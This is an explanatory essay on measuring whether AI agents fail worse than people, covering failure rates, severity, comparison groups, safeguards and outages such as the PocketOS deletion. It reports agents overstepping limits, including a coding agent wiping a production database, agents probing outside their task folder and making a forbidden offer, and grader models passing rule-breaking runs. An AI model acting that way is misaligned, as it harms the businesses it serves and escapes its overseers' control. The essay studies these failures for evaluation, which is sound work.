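# Human baselines for judging whether AI agents fail worse than people

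## What it means to fail worse than people

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and caused a 30-hour outage (Mallett, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, 2026). The deletion proves that an agent can fail in this way, but not that agents do so more often than people. One event doesn't show how many tasks such agents finished without harm that month, or how many databases engineers with the same access deleted by mistake. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, by the public health researchers Jiang and Colditz (2026), makes the general point that incident reports without a defined population at risk provide neither event rates nor valid comparisons.

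A human baseline fills that gap by measuring how people perform, so that evaluators can compare an AI system with them. Baselines are hardest to build where failures are rare and severe, as when an agent destroys a company's records, gives a patient dangerous advice or hits a pedestrian. They are also most wanted there, because it is natural to ask after such a failure whether a person would have done as badly. The answer depends on what "worse" means, and the word has several meanings that can give opposite answers.

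### Basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools or machinery rather than only answering questions. Other definitions are similar. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) requires agents to have tools for taking actions, such as running code.

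*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends building a human baseline by giving a large sample of people the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. The baseline depends on who those people are and the conditions they work under, which is why *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) treats claims of "human-level" performance as dependent on both the benchmark and the sample of people.

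Exposure is the amount of opportunity to fail, such as miles driven, patients treated or changes deployed. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. Epidemiologists distinguish this from risk, which ERIC Notebook's *Risk and Rate Measures in Cohort Studies* (2015) defines as new cases divided by the number of people at risk at the start. The rate ratio is the agent's failure rate divided by the human failure rate, so a value below 1 means the agent fails less often. Both rates must use the same units, as CTSpedia's *Measure of Association* notes. In its example, a drug study had 12.02 events per 1,000 person-years among users and 11.86 among non-users, which gives a rate ratio of 1.01, or almost no difference.

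A severe failure is one whose harm exceeds a threshold that the evaluators set before they examine the data. Severity given failure is how harmful the failures are, measured for example by the share that are severe.

### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that agents fail worse than people may mean that they fail more often, that their failures do more harm when they happen, or that they cause more severe failures for the same amount of work. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the third, and neither does evidence for the second. A simple identity connects them:

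severe-failure rate = failure rate × share of failures that are severe

Suppose an agent fails 20 times in 10,000 tasks, and 5% of its failures are severe. People doing the same tasks fail 50 times, and 1% of their failures are severe.

| | Agent | People | Agent ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 10,000 tasks | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Share of failures that are severe | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Severe failures per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

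The agent fails 0.4 times as often as people, but its failures are five times as likely to be severe, so it causes twice as many severe failures (0.4 × 5 = 2). At that failure rate, it would cause fewer severe failures than people only if its failures were less than 2.5 times as likely as theirs to be severe.

Severity given failure is the easiest of these figures to misread. If the developer eliminates ten of the agent's harmless failures, the agent fails 10 times in 10,000 tasks instead of 20, and one of those failures is still severe. The severe share doubles from 5% to 10%, though nobody suffers more harm. Similarly, a worker who makes many trivial mistakes will have a low severe share because those mistakes add to the total number of failures.

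Safety engineers have multiplied frequency by severity to estimate risk for decades. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues apply to AI agents a formula from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in which risk is the probability of a violation times the expected severity of a violation. If a severe violation scores 1 and any other scores 0, the formula becomes the identity above. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on work that included customer-service requests such as refunds and changed bookings. A language model then judged whether each run had broken rules, such as those on identity checks and correct charges. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. No people did the tasks, so the rate ratio against people remains unknown.

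### Per task, per hour, per action or per user

All the rates in the table are per task. If a person needs an hour for each task and the agent completes ten an hour, the people spend 10,000 hours on the work and the agent 1,000. People then fail 5 times per 1,000 hours and the agent 20 times. The same failures give a rate ratio of 0.4 per task but 4 per hour. For severe failures, the ratio rises from 2 to 20.

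Speed differences of this size are real. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, collected 48 human and 64 agent runs on the same 16 tasks, which ranged from data analysis to design. On the tasks that both completed, the agents, which were systems of 2025, took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. An agent with the same failure rate per task as a person would therefore look about eight and a half times as bad per hour, and about 28 times as bad per action. (In fact the agents also succeeded less often per task, by 32.5% to 49.5%.)

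The action is an especially hard unit to define consistently. An average human run in that study produced about 5,831 recorded actions, mostly keystrokes, scrolls and clicks, which the researchers reduced to 981 by merging consecutive ones. The merging alone would multiply a human failure rate per action by about six. Even then, human and agent actions were not equivalent, since one human action might be typing a short phrase and one agent action might be writing an entire file.

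Jiang and Colditz count in tasks because an hour of clock time covers different amounts of work when models run at different speeds. In their data, the rate also depends heavily on whether one counts tasks or workers. They gave 200 agents the same 18 tasks and recorded "probing", meaning going beyond the assignment, for instance by opening something outside the task folder. Agents probed in 18% of tasks, but 36% of the agents probed at least once. Someone about to hand over one more task can use the first figure, while someone deciding how many of the agents need watching can use the second.

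A small rate per action can also become a large rate per task. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. The agent runs that Wang and colleagues collected averaged 34 actions. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a quarter of these runs would contain at least one irreversible action. This is an illustration, because irreversible actions surely cluster in certain kinds of work, and most are presumably harmless (Anthropic's example is an email to a customer). Anthropic also notes that a sample of single calls gives extra weight to deployments that make many of them, and cannot be used to tell how actions combine into sequences.

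Counting by users also shows that an agent can repeat one mistake many times. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a login check written by the agent of Lovable, a service for building applications. The check blocked the people it should have admitted, and vice versa. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. This could count as one faulty piece of code, more than 170 faulty applications or many thousands of affected people. A programmer who makes the same mistake for one client usually harms only that client, although errors in widely shared code spread in the same way whoever wrote them.

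The right unit for measuring failure rates depends on the purpose. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat exposure as part of what an evaluation is trying to measure, and object to adding it afterwards as a correction (*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*). An employer deciding whether to give a fixed amount of work to people or to an agent should compare failures per task. A supervisor who wants to know how much can go wrong before anyone steps in should look at failures per hour. For a customer, the relevant figure is closer to failures per user served.

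### Where to draw the line for severe harm

The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), defines an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the draft (2025), "serious harm" to health covers life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment, and conditions that cause or prolong a hospital stay. Another firm, DLA Piper (2025), reports that businesses have criticised the Act for leaving many terms vague or undefined.

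*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale whose fourth level, "severe", begins at mass casualties or $100 million in losses. A patient who stays longer in hospital because of an agent's mistake could meet the Act's definition but would fall far below the survey's. A comparison with people may be feasible at the Act's threshold, but at the survey's, almost all ordinary workers and agents will score zero, so the data will not separate them. The survey's level also runs from $100 million to $10 billion, so losses from two failures in the same category can differ a hundredfold.

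Evaluators need to choose the severity threshold before they look at the failures, because when severe failures are rare, reclassifying one can decide the result. In the worked example, the agent has one severe failure in 10,000 tasks. If an analyst raises the threshold just above that failure, the agent's severe-failure rate drops to zero.

Evaluators need to record irreversible harm separately, because the size of a harm doesn't determine whether it can be undone. A bank can refund a large mistaken payment, but nobody can take back confidential information once a customer has read it. It may also take time to learn whether harm is permanent. PocketOS's founder at first described three months of reservations as gone, but the company recovered its data two days later. In a fair comparison, evaluators assess harm by agents and by people at the same point, say 30 days after the event.

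### When expected loss and a threshold disagree

A threshold separates failures into those above it and those below it, but differences in severity within each group don't count. The usual alternative is expected loss, which assigns a loss to each failure and divides the total by the amount of work done. The running example shows when the two measures rank the same two workers differently.

Let an ordinary failure count as a loss of 1 unit and a severe failure as a loss of L units. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent has 19 ordinary failures and 1 severe one, for an expected loss of 19 + L. People have 49.5 ordinary failures and 0.5 severe ones, for an expected loss of 49.5 + 0.5L. The two losses are equal when L = 61. People cause the larger loss when L is below 61, and the agent does when L is above it. On the threshold measure, the agent's rate is twice the human rate whatever L is.

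The comparison therefore depends on the weights, and weights that look reasonable can greatly understate how bad catastrophes are. Rabanser and colleagues score a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1, so a high-severity violation counts as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. If the ordinary failures in the example count as low and the severe ones as high, the agent's total is 5.75 and the people's about 12.9, and the agent looks more than twice as safe. But if an ordinary failure costs $1,000 and a severe one $1 million, the agent's loss is $1,019,000, nearly twice the people's $549,500.

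Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Aviation also uses a threshold that no number of smooth landings can offset. The paper cites the US regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

However, a threshold ignores how far a loss exceeds it. If the threshold is $100,000, a worker who causes two losses of $150,000 ranks as worse than a worker who causes one loss of $20 million. Anyone comparing agents with people should report both the expected loss and the number of losses above the threshold, and state the cost ratio at which the ranking by expected loss would reverse.

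### Doing harm and failing to act

An omission is a failure to do something needed, such as a nurse missing a dose, while a commission is a harmful act, such as giving the wrong drug. They call for different remedies. Omissions can occur only where the worker should act, and commissions only where the worker should refrain from something, so each needs its own measure of exposure to opportunities to fail.

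*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a test. An agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, among colleagues played by language models. The 100 workdays contain 566 checks, of which 28.6% concern things the agent must not do. In one workday, the agent is a television programming director who has to find room for an advertiser whose show has lost its slot, and may not offer a replacement until the sales manager agrees. The best agent made the offer too early in two of its three attempts. In one of those attempts, it then tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

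Nine of the models ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The higher level cut failures to act by 30%, from 17.9 to 12.5 per 100 checks, but cut failures to hold back by only 10%, from 27.9 to 25.1. The extra computation helped the agents finish the job much more than it helped them stay within its limits, so failures to hold back made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

Professionals also did the agent's job, and the researchers graded them on the same checks for 27 of the tasks. The average agent scored 26 percentage points higher than the professionals on technical checks and 21 points higher on most checks about working with others. On discretion and fairness, which include keeping confidences, it scored 1 point higher, with a 95% interval from 11 points behind to 15 ahead. The conditions favoured the agents, because the professionals did not know the company and worked against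 a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. But the professionals had an AI assistant on 126 of the 186 workdays, so the results don't show how well people do unaided. Even so, a single overall score would have hidden the one area where the agents had no clear advantage.

Commissions are also easy for a grader to overlook, because the work gets done. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without showing them the list of checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. In 39% of the lapses they let pass, the grading model described the act that broke the rule and judged it correct. To count commissions, an evaluator has to list beforehand what the worker may not do and apply the same list to people and agents.

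### Worse than people, or worse than no agent

The comparison so far has been with people who do the same work now, which suits a choice between an agent and a person. Deciding whether to deploy an agent at all requires comparing it with what would happen without it. The alternative may be no service, as with a patient who would otherwise get no medical advice.

Low prices make it common for organisations to give agents work they would never have hired a person to do. Wang and colleagues found that human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model it used. Without the agent, such work would not be done, so a human failure rate does not describe the alternative.

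In the earlier example, the agent causes 1 severe failure in 10,000 tasks, and people would cause 0.5 if they did them all. Suppose the organisation can afford people for only 4,000 of the tasks, and leaving a task undone leads to severe harm 3 times in 10,000. Without the agent, people cause 0.2 severe failures on the tasks they do, and the 6,000 undone tasks lead to another 1.8 cases of severe harm. That makes 2 in total, against 1 with the agent, so using the agent halves the severe harm even though it fails severely twice as often per task as people do.

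The conclusion depends on how much harm neglected work causes. If leaving those 6,000 tasks undone causes no harm, the total without the agent is 0.2, and deploying it makes severe harm five times as frequent. The harm from neglected work is also the hardest quantity to obtain. Evaluators can watch people work and count their failures, but they must estimate the harm from undone work by studying places or periods in which nobody provided the service.

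## Which people to compare with: novices, typical workers and experts

The people in a human baseline could be trainees in their first month, the staff an agent would replace, or the best specialists in the country. An agent may fail less often than the trainees but much more often than the specialists. Evaluators would learn something different from each comparison.

| Comparison group | Question it answers | What it hides |
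|---|---|---|
| Novices | Could the agent take over work that now goes to beginners? | How quickly beginners improve, and how often a supervisor catches their errors |
| Workers the agent would replace | Would this employer have fewer failures after the change? | Whether these workers are unusually good or bad at the job |
| Everyone now doing the task | Would total harm fall if the agent took a random share of the work? | Differences between people, including a few who may cause much of the harm |
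| Careful and competent practitioners | Does the agent meet the standard expected of each individual? | Harm from the careless people who do some of the work |
| Top specialists | How well can anyone do this work? | How few customers or patients can get a specialist |
| A modelled ideal person | Could an attentive person have avoided this particular failure? | Whatever the model leaves out, such as lapses of attention |

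Employers usually give easy cases to beginners and hard ones to specialists, so a specialist can have more bad outcomes than a beginner and still be much better at any given case. To compare them fairly, evaluators need to give both groups the same cases or adjust for difficulty. One person can also belong to two groups. The professionals in *CoworkerBench*, for example, were experts in the job but new to the workplace.

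### The average driver and the careful driver

Regulators of driverless cars have had to choose among these groups. The law reform bodies of England and Wales and of Scotland considered three standards for Britain: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident, and safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

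The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses two baselines. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that British roads are safer with the vehicles than without them. The department's draft principles require safety equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, and no higher.

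This is a higher bar than the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and people who have the skill to drive well but don't always take care. (Waymo's measured crash rates are mostly comparisons with an average of this kind.)

The careful driver is harder to measure, because crash records don't show how careful each driver usually is. The department considered a numerical target, such as matching the safest given percentage of drivers, but decided against it. Britain has too few automated vehicles to produce statistically meaningful results soon, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The department proposes to assess behaviour instead, including whether the vehicle anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules and adapts to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one qualified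 to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Both approaches assume that a vehicle that behaves like a careful driver will also crash as rarely as one. That may be wrong if the vehicle fails in a way no examiner thought to test.

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, contains two mathematical models of a careful driver that help regulators decide whether such a person could have prevented a given crash. In the first, the driver's reaction is fixed. When a car in the next lane drifts more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. In the second, the driver predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the risk.

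In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) ran both models through 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in front of an American volunteer. The fixed-reaction model braked in 34 events. It braked later than the real driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second, and crashed in three. The path-predicting model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the driver in 28 of the 38 events, including once for a car two lanes away.

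A car tested against the late model could pass even though it crashes where ordinary people do not. A car tested against the early model could fail because of a crash that no careful person would have avoided. The volunteers were not an elite group: 66% were under 35, against 32% of licensed American drivers, and the researchers think they drove at about the average level or below it. (They all avoided a crash, but this is partly by design, since the study used only near-crashes.)

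Regulators still use this standard despite these difficulties. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted rules in June 2026 requiring fully automated vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

### A driver who never looks away

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, built a driver model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) write that Waymo's software must do about as well as NIEON or better across groups of test scenarios. They acknowledge that no human performs at this level, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

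NIEON's response time depends on how quickly a danger becomes clear. Analysts watch video of a conflict and mark two moments: the first surprising sign of danger, such as unexpected brake lights, and the point at which the danger is unmistakable. The time between them is the ramp-up time. From this, a straight line fitted to real conflicts predicts how long a person takes to begin braking or steering after the first sign. For rear-end conflicts, Waymo's researchers fitted the line to 36 crashes and near-crashes of unimpaired drivers who had their eyes on the road:

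response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

The predicted response time is 0.63 seconds if the car ahead brakes so hard that the danger is clear at once, and 1.57 seconds if the danger takes 2 seconds to become clear. The fixed-reaction model in Regulation 157 uses a response time of 1.15 seconds however fast the danger develops. Real drivers' response times vary widely around the predicted time, but NIEON always responds at that time, so it never has the unusually slow responses that turn some conflicts into severe crashes.

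*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In 39 simulations, the software replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 20 of these crashes without any emergency manoeuvre, and in three it was struck from behind and could do nothing. The researchers reran the remaining 16 conflicts with NIEON making the emergency response.

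The software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The software cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. Scanlon and colleagues explain that the software did better mainly because it responded earlier. NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before impact in three of its six crashes.

A difference of two crashes in one city is weak evidence that the software responds better than an attentive person, and Waymo built both the software and the benchmark. The design did favour NIEON in one respect, by counting only the best result from braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, whereas a person has to choose one. NIEON also started each conflict at the software's speed and position, so the comparison doesn't test how cautiously it would have driven beforehand. In one case it did worse than the human in the original crash, who had been driving slightly more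 slowly.

A larger limitation is that all 16 conflicts began with someone else's mistake. In separate simulations, the software replaced the 52 drivers who had started the crashes, and it avoided every crash. But those simulations only test whether the software repeats human mistakes, and software can make mistakes that people would not.

Waymo (2026) has since introduced another model driver, ReD, based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). ReD also models how a driver anticipates trouble and decides whether to brake or swerve, so it covers some of what NIEON leaves out.

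### When a few people cause much of the harm

*Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) covers 66,426 malpractice claims paid on behalf of US physicians from 2005 to 2014. About 1% of physicians, each with at least two paid claims, accounted for 32% of the claims. If the claims had fallen on physicians at random, those with two or more would have accounted for only about 7%, so chance explains little of the concentration. Specialty explains some of it, because surgeons do riskier work than psychiatrists.

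Paid claims are a selective record of injuries. A patient has to notice an injury, connect it with the care, pursue a claim and obtain a payment, and most patients injured by negligence never file a claim. A settlement may also name the hospital but not the doctor. A physician with several paid claims may have made more mistakes than colleagues, or may have had patients with larger losses and better lawyers.

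When failures are concentrated like this, whether an agent is judged to fail more than people depends on which summary of human performance the evaluator uses. In the earlier example, people failed 50 times in 10,000 tasks and the agent 20 times. If all workers do the same number of tasks, the human mean would still be 50 if the best tenth failed 5 times per 10,000, the middle 80% failed 15 times and the worst tenth failed 375 times.

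| Human baseline | Failures per 10,000 tasks | Agent ÷ people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all workers | 50 | 0.4 |
| Median worker | 15 | 1.3 |
| Best tenth | 5 | 4 |

The agent's failure rate is less than half the workers' mean rate, yet 90% of the workers fail less often than the agent. Giving the agent all the work would reduce failures from 50 to 20 per 10,000 tasks, while giving it only the work of the worst tenth would reduce them to 14.5. A comparison with the mean would justify replacing everyone, even though replacing only the worst tenth would prevent more failures.

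For rare failures, the median number per person is often zero. Most US physicians had no paid claim in the ten years, so an agent with even one would look worse than the median physician. But some people with clean records are just lucky, so an evaluator who wants a baseline from the best tenth of people should choose them by their records in one period and measure their failures in another.

The choice of what to average also matters. Scanlon and colleagues point out that someone who always responded to conflicts like the average driver would probably crash much less than the average driver does. Real people's attention varies, and an average response time doesn't show their slowest responses.

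Differences between people also limit how far one mistake spreads, whereas copies of a model share its weaknesses. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each hire a different doctor, and each doctor has a 1% chance of a dangerous blind spot. About ten hospitals will have the problem. If they all use one model with the same 1% chance, the expected number is still ten, but either none of the hospitals or all 1,000 will have the problem. However, a developer can correct every copy at once, which no hospital can do with its doctors. Evaluators shouldn't treat thousands of runs of one model as a sample of different workers, because they are a very precise measurement of one worker.

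### Small and poorly described groups of experts

Medical studies often compare AI systems with very few experts. Santos and Amorim-Lopes (2025), in *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, reviewed 56 studies of models for cancer care. The tests of whether the models were useful involved 499 clinicians in total, or about nine per study. (The average is somewhat higher if the studies that used existing clinical tools for comparison involved no clinicians.)

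A random panel of 12 can give a rough idea of typical performance, but it will usually miss the people who cause a large share of severe failures. If they make up 1% of the profession, the panel has only an 11% chance of including one of them. When it misses them, its failure rate will underestimate the profession's average, and the agent will look worse by comparison.

Some panels are smaller still. *Artificial intelligence as a diagnostic aid in cross-sectional radiological imaging* (Fowler, Blencowe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of AI that reads scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Only four compared the AI with radiologists, each using two to four radiologists with varying years of experience. By the review's count, ten of the 15 relied on a single clinician's assessment, apparently as the standard for grading the AI. If that clinician missed a tumour that the AI found, the AI's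 correct finding would count as an error.

Panels are also rarely random samples. A doctor with a bad record has little reason to volunteer for a test of diagnostic skill, so volunteers may be better than their colleagues. The bias can also run the other way, as it probably did with the young drivers in the near-crash study. Evaluators can help readers judge how representative a panel is by reporting how many people they invited, how many took part, and how the participants compare with the workforce in age, experience and specialty.

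Credentials are weak evidence of current skill. For example, nearly everyone who drives drunk once passed a driving test. Evaluators learn more by giving candidates a qualifying test on cases not used in the comparison and publishing the scores. But the test measures what people can do while being watched, and a skilled person may still be careless on an ordinary day. If severe failures come mostly from lapses, evaluators need records of everyday work to identify the careful practitioners.

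The group also has to fit the task. General physicians who answer questions from a specialty they do not practise will make human performance look worse than it is. For an everyday task, such as cancelling a subscription on a manipulative website, ordinary users are the right people to test.

### Should the standard be the average person or the competent one?

The argument for comparing with the average person is based on total harm. The average includes drunk and tired drivers because they are on the road. If an automated car takes over a random mile of driving, expected harm falls whenever the car is safer than that average. Waiting for a better car can therefore lead to more deaths. Scanlon and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Kalra and Groves, who found that society would gain more from cars slightly safer than human drivers now than from much safer cars later.

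However, agents rarely take over a random share of the work. A robotaxi trip may replace a drunk person's drive home or a ride with a sober taxi driver. In the example above, the agent beat the average but still caused more failures wherever it replaced one of the better 90% of workers. An average can also hide harm shifting from one group to another, for instance if a car prevents many crashes between vehicles but hits more pedestrians. The Department for Transport says that overall gains in safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users.

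Supporters of the competent-person standard argue that society already holds individuals to it. A driver who hits a pedestrian can't excuse it by showing that the average driver, counting drunk drivers, does so just as often. Supporters see even less reason for leniency with a model that controls thousands of cars, because its weaknesses appear in all of them. The standard also suits investigations of single failures, where investigators must decide whether an attentive person would have stopped in time. It has some public support too. In workshops that the department commissioned, people accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average.

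The main difficulty is that nobody can count this person's failures directly. The two models in Regulation 157 are based on the same phrase, but one brakes too late and the other too early. A regulator who chooses a very demanding version of this person may keep out cars that would have saved lives.

A car can meet either standard without meeting the other, so it makes sense to apply both, as the British Act does. Cars slightly safer than the average driver could make the roads safer and still drive worse than careful people, while cars as safe as careful people could leave the roads no safer if the people they replaced were already careful drivers. An employer considering an agent needs the same two comparisons. The workers it would replace are the right group for estimating how total harm will change, and competent practitioners are the right group for judging whether a particular failure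 was acceptable.

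## Working conditions and safeguards on each side

Records of human failure describe people working inside organisations. An engineer with access to a company's main database usually has training, limited permissions, a colleague who reviews risky changes and a backup from the night before. The engineer also risks losing their job over a serious mistake, and the employer risks a lawsuit, so both have reasons to be careful. Training and liability make errors less common, while safeguards such as permission limits, reviews and backups stop errors from causing harm.

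A record of harm reflects both the worker's performance and the organisation's safeguards. An agent that works with fewer safeguards than people can make fewer errors and still cause more harm. Evaluators can compare people and agents with no safeguards for either, with the same safeguards for both, or under their respective working conditions.

### What each comparison can prove

Comparing AI agents and people without safeguards shows which make more errors. Evaluators can run this comparison only where errors do no damage, such as in a copy of a company's systems, because no company should let anyone change its live systems without backups. The result helps an organisation decide how much protection a worker needs, but it doesn't show how much harm will reach customers.

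If both sides have the same safeguards, the comparison shows which worker would cause less harm in a particular job, which an employer needs to know when the job's safeguards will stay as they are. However, the same safeguard may not work equally well on people and agents. Having to type a database's name before deleting it makes most people stop and read the name, while an agent can enter the name like any other text. A reviewer who has spent years catching human mistakes may not recognise an agent's. Some safeguards apply to only one side. For example, Prisma's database tool blocks the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person consents.

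Comparing people and agents as deployed shows which arrangement currently causes more harm, which is what customers and insurers care about. It can't show whether the agent or a missing safeguard caused the difference. The comparison also goes out of date as soon as the company changes a permission.

### The safeguard chain

An error causes harm only if every safeguard fails:

probability of harm = probability of error × probability that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones did

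Suppose a person errs once in 1,000 actions, review misses 10% of the errors, and recovery fails in 5% of those missed cases. The probability of harm per action is 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 5 harms per million actions. An agent that errs half as often but has no safeguards causes 500 harms per million actions, because all of its errors cause harm.

| Harms per million actions | People | Agent | Agent ÷ people |
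|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has safeguards | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Both have the same safeguards | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Only people have safeguards | 5 | 500 | 100 |

The agent makes half as many errors as people but does 100 times as much harm. Because it makes fewer errors, it could do as little harm as people with slightly weaker safeguards than theirs, letting through 1% of errors instead of 0.5%.

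The multiplication is correct only if the 5% describes the errors that review missed. Suppose instead that engineers test recovery on a sample of all errors and find that it fails in 5% of them. People make 1,000 errors per million actions, so 50 can't be recovered from. If review misses 100 errors at random, about 5 of those will be unrecoverable, and people will cause about 5 harms per million actions. But if all 50 unrecoverable errors are among the 100 that review misses, people will cause 50 harms, ten times as many, with the same 10% miss rate for review and 5% failure rate for recovery.

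Safeguards often fail together because their failures share a cause. An exhausted team may approve a bad change at three in the morning and then bungle the restoration. One deletion can remove both the data and the backup if the company stores them in the same place. When one copy of a model reviews another's work, it may miss an error for the same reason the other copy made it.

### Estimating human error from working conditions

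The human error rate in the example was assumed. Human reliability analysis, a field that developed largely around nuclear power, estimates such rates from the conditions people work in. One widely used method is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis). *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces where the method's numbers came from.

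An analyst first decides whether a task is diagnosis, such as working out why an alarm has sounded, or action, such as turning a valve. The nominal error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then multiplies that probability by a value for each of eight conditions, including the three below.

| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Barely adequate time | × 10 | × 10 |
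| Extra time | × 0.1 | × 0.1 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Extreme stress | × 5 | × 5 |
| Low experience or training | × 10 | × 3 |
| High experience or training | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |

An operator who has barely enough time to carry out an action, is under high stress and is highly trained has an estimated error rate of 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.01, ten times the nominal rate. With the safeguards in the earlier example, the operator would cause 50 harms per million actions instead of 5. An evaluator who measures people in calm conditions will therefore get a baseline error rate that is much too low for emergency work.

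For a poorly trained operator who has to diagnose a fault under the same pressure, the estimated probability of error is 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. SPAR-H has a correction formula for cases with three or more adverse conditions, which reduces the estimate to about 0.67.

The data behind the method are old and sparse. The nominal rate for actions comes from a 1975 reactor safety study, which estimated how often someone activates the wrong switch, and from similar examples in a 1983 handbook. Where the handbook had no suitable figure, the developers relied on other methods or on expert judgement, as they did for many of the conditions that improve performance. Some values changed substantially between versions. The 1995 version multiplied every error probability by 10 for poor teamwork, but later versions put poor teamwork in a broader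 category that multiplies diagnosis errors by 2 and action errors by 5. For diagnosis under extreme stress, the error probability is 0.25 in the handbook and 0.05 in SPAR-H. Researchers have few data on such conditions, partly because it is hard to justify putting people through them.

Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the effects of the conditions may not multiply as the method assumes, and that the conditions may not be independent. People who are short of time are usually also stressed, so multiplying by both values may count part of the effect twice. Analysts can also reach different estimates for the same task. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since developed a method intended partly to reduce that variation.

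SPAR-H is more useful to an evaluator of agents as a list of conditions to record than as a source of human error rates. Its figures describe control-room crews, and there is no reason to expect them to fit programmers. They fit agents even less well, because an agent doesn't get tired at night, and unclear labels or missing instructions may affect it either more or less than they affect a person.

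### Three outages

Three failures in cloud software show how much depends on these conditions. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted the company's main database. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage after engineers let its coding agent Kiro make changes. The PocketOS deletion happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry.

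| | GitLab | Amazon | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | An engineer | Kiro, according to employees | The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Access | Direct access to the database servers | An operator's permissions | A token with rights over the whole account |
| Confirmation | None reported | No approval by a second person | None |
| Backups | Regular backups had failed, but a six-hour-old copy existed | Not described by Amazon | Backups disappeared with the data, but an offsite copy existed |
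| Speed | About 300 GB gone before the engineer stopped the command | Not reported | 9 seconds |
| Recovery | About 18 hours, with some six hours of data lost | 13 hours | Two days, with all data recovered |

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that spam and a mistaken attempt to remove an employee's account had overloaded the database, and that the standby server had stopped copying the main one. To restart the copying, engineers had to empty the standby's data directory. The copying command then hung without explanation. At about 23:30 an engineer went to empty the directory again, but emptied the one on the main server by mistake. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) lists the engineers' tiredness among the causes.

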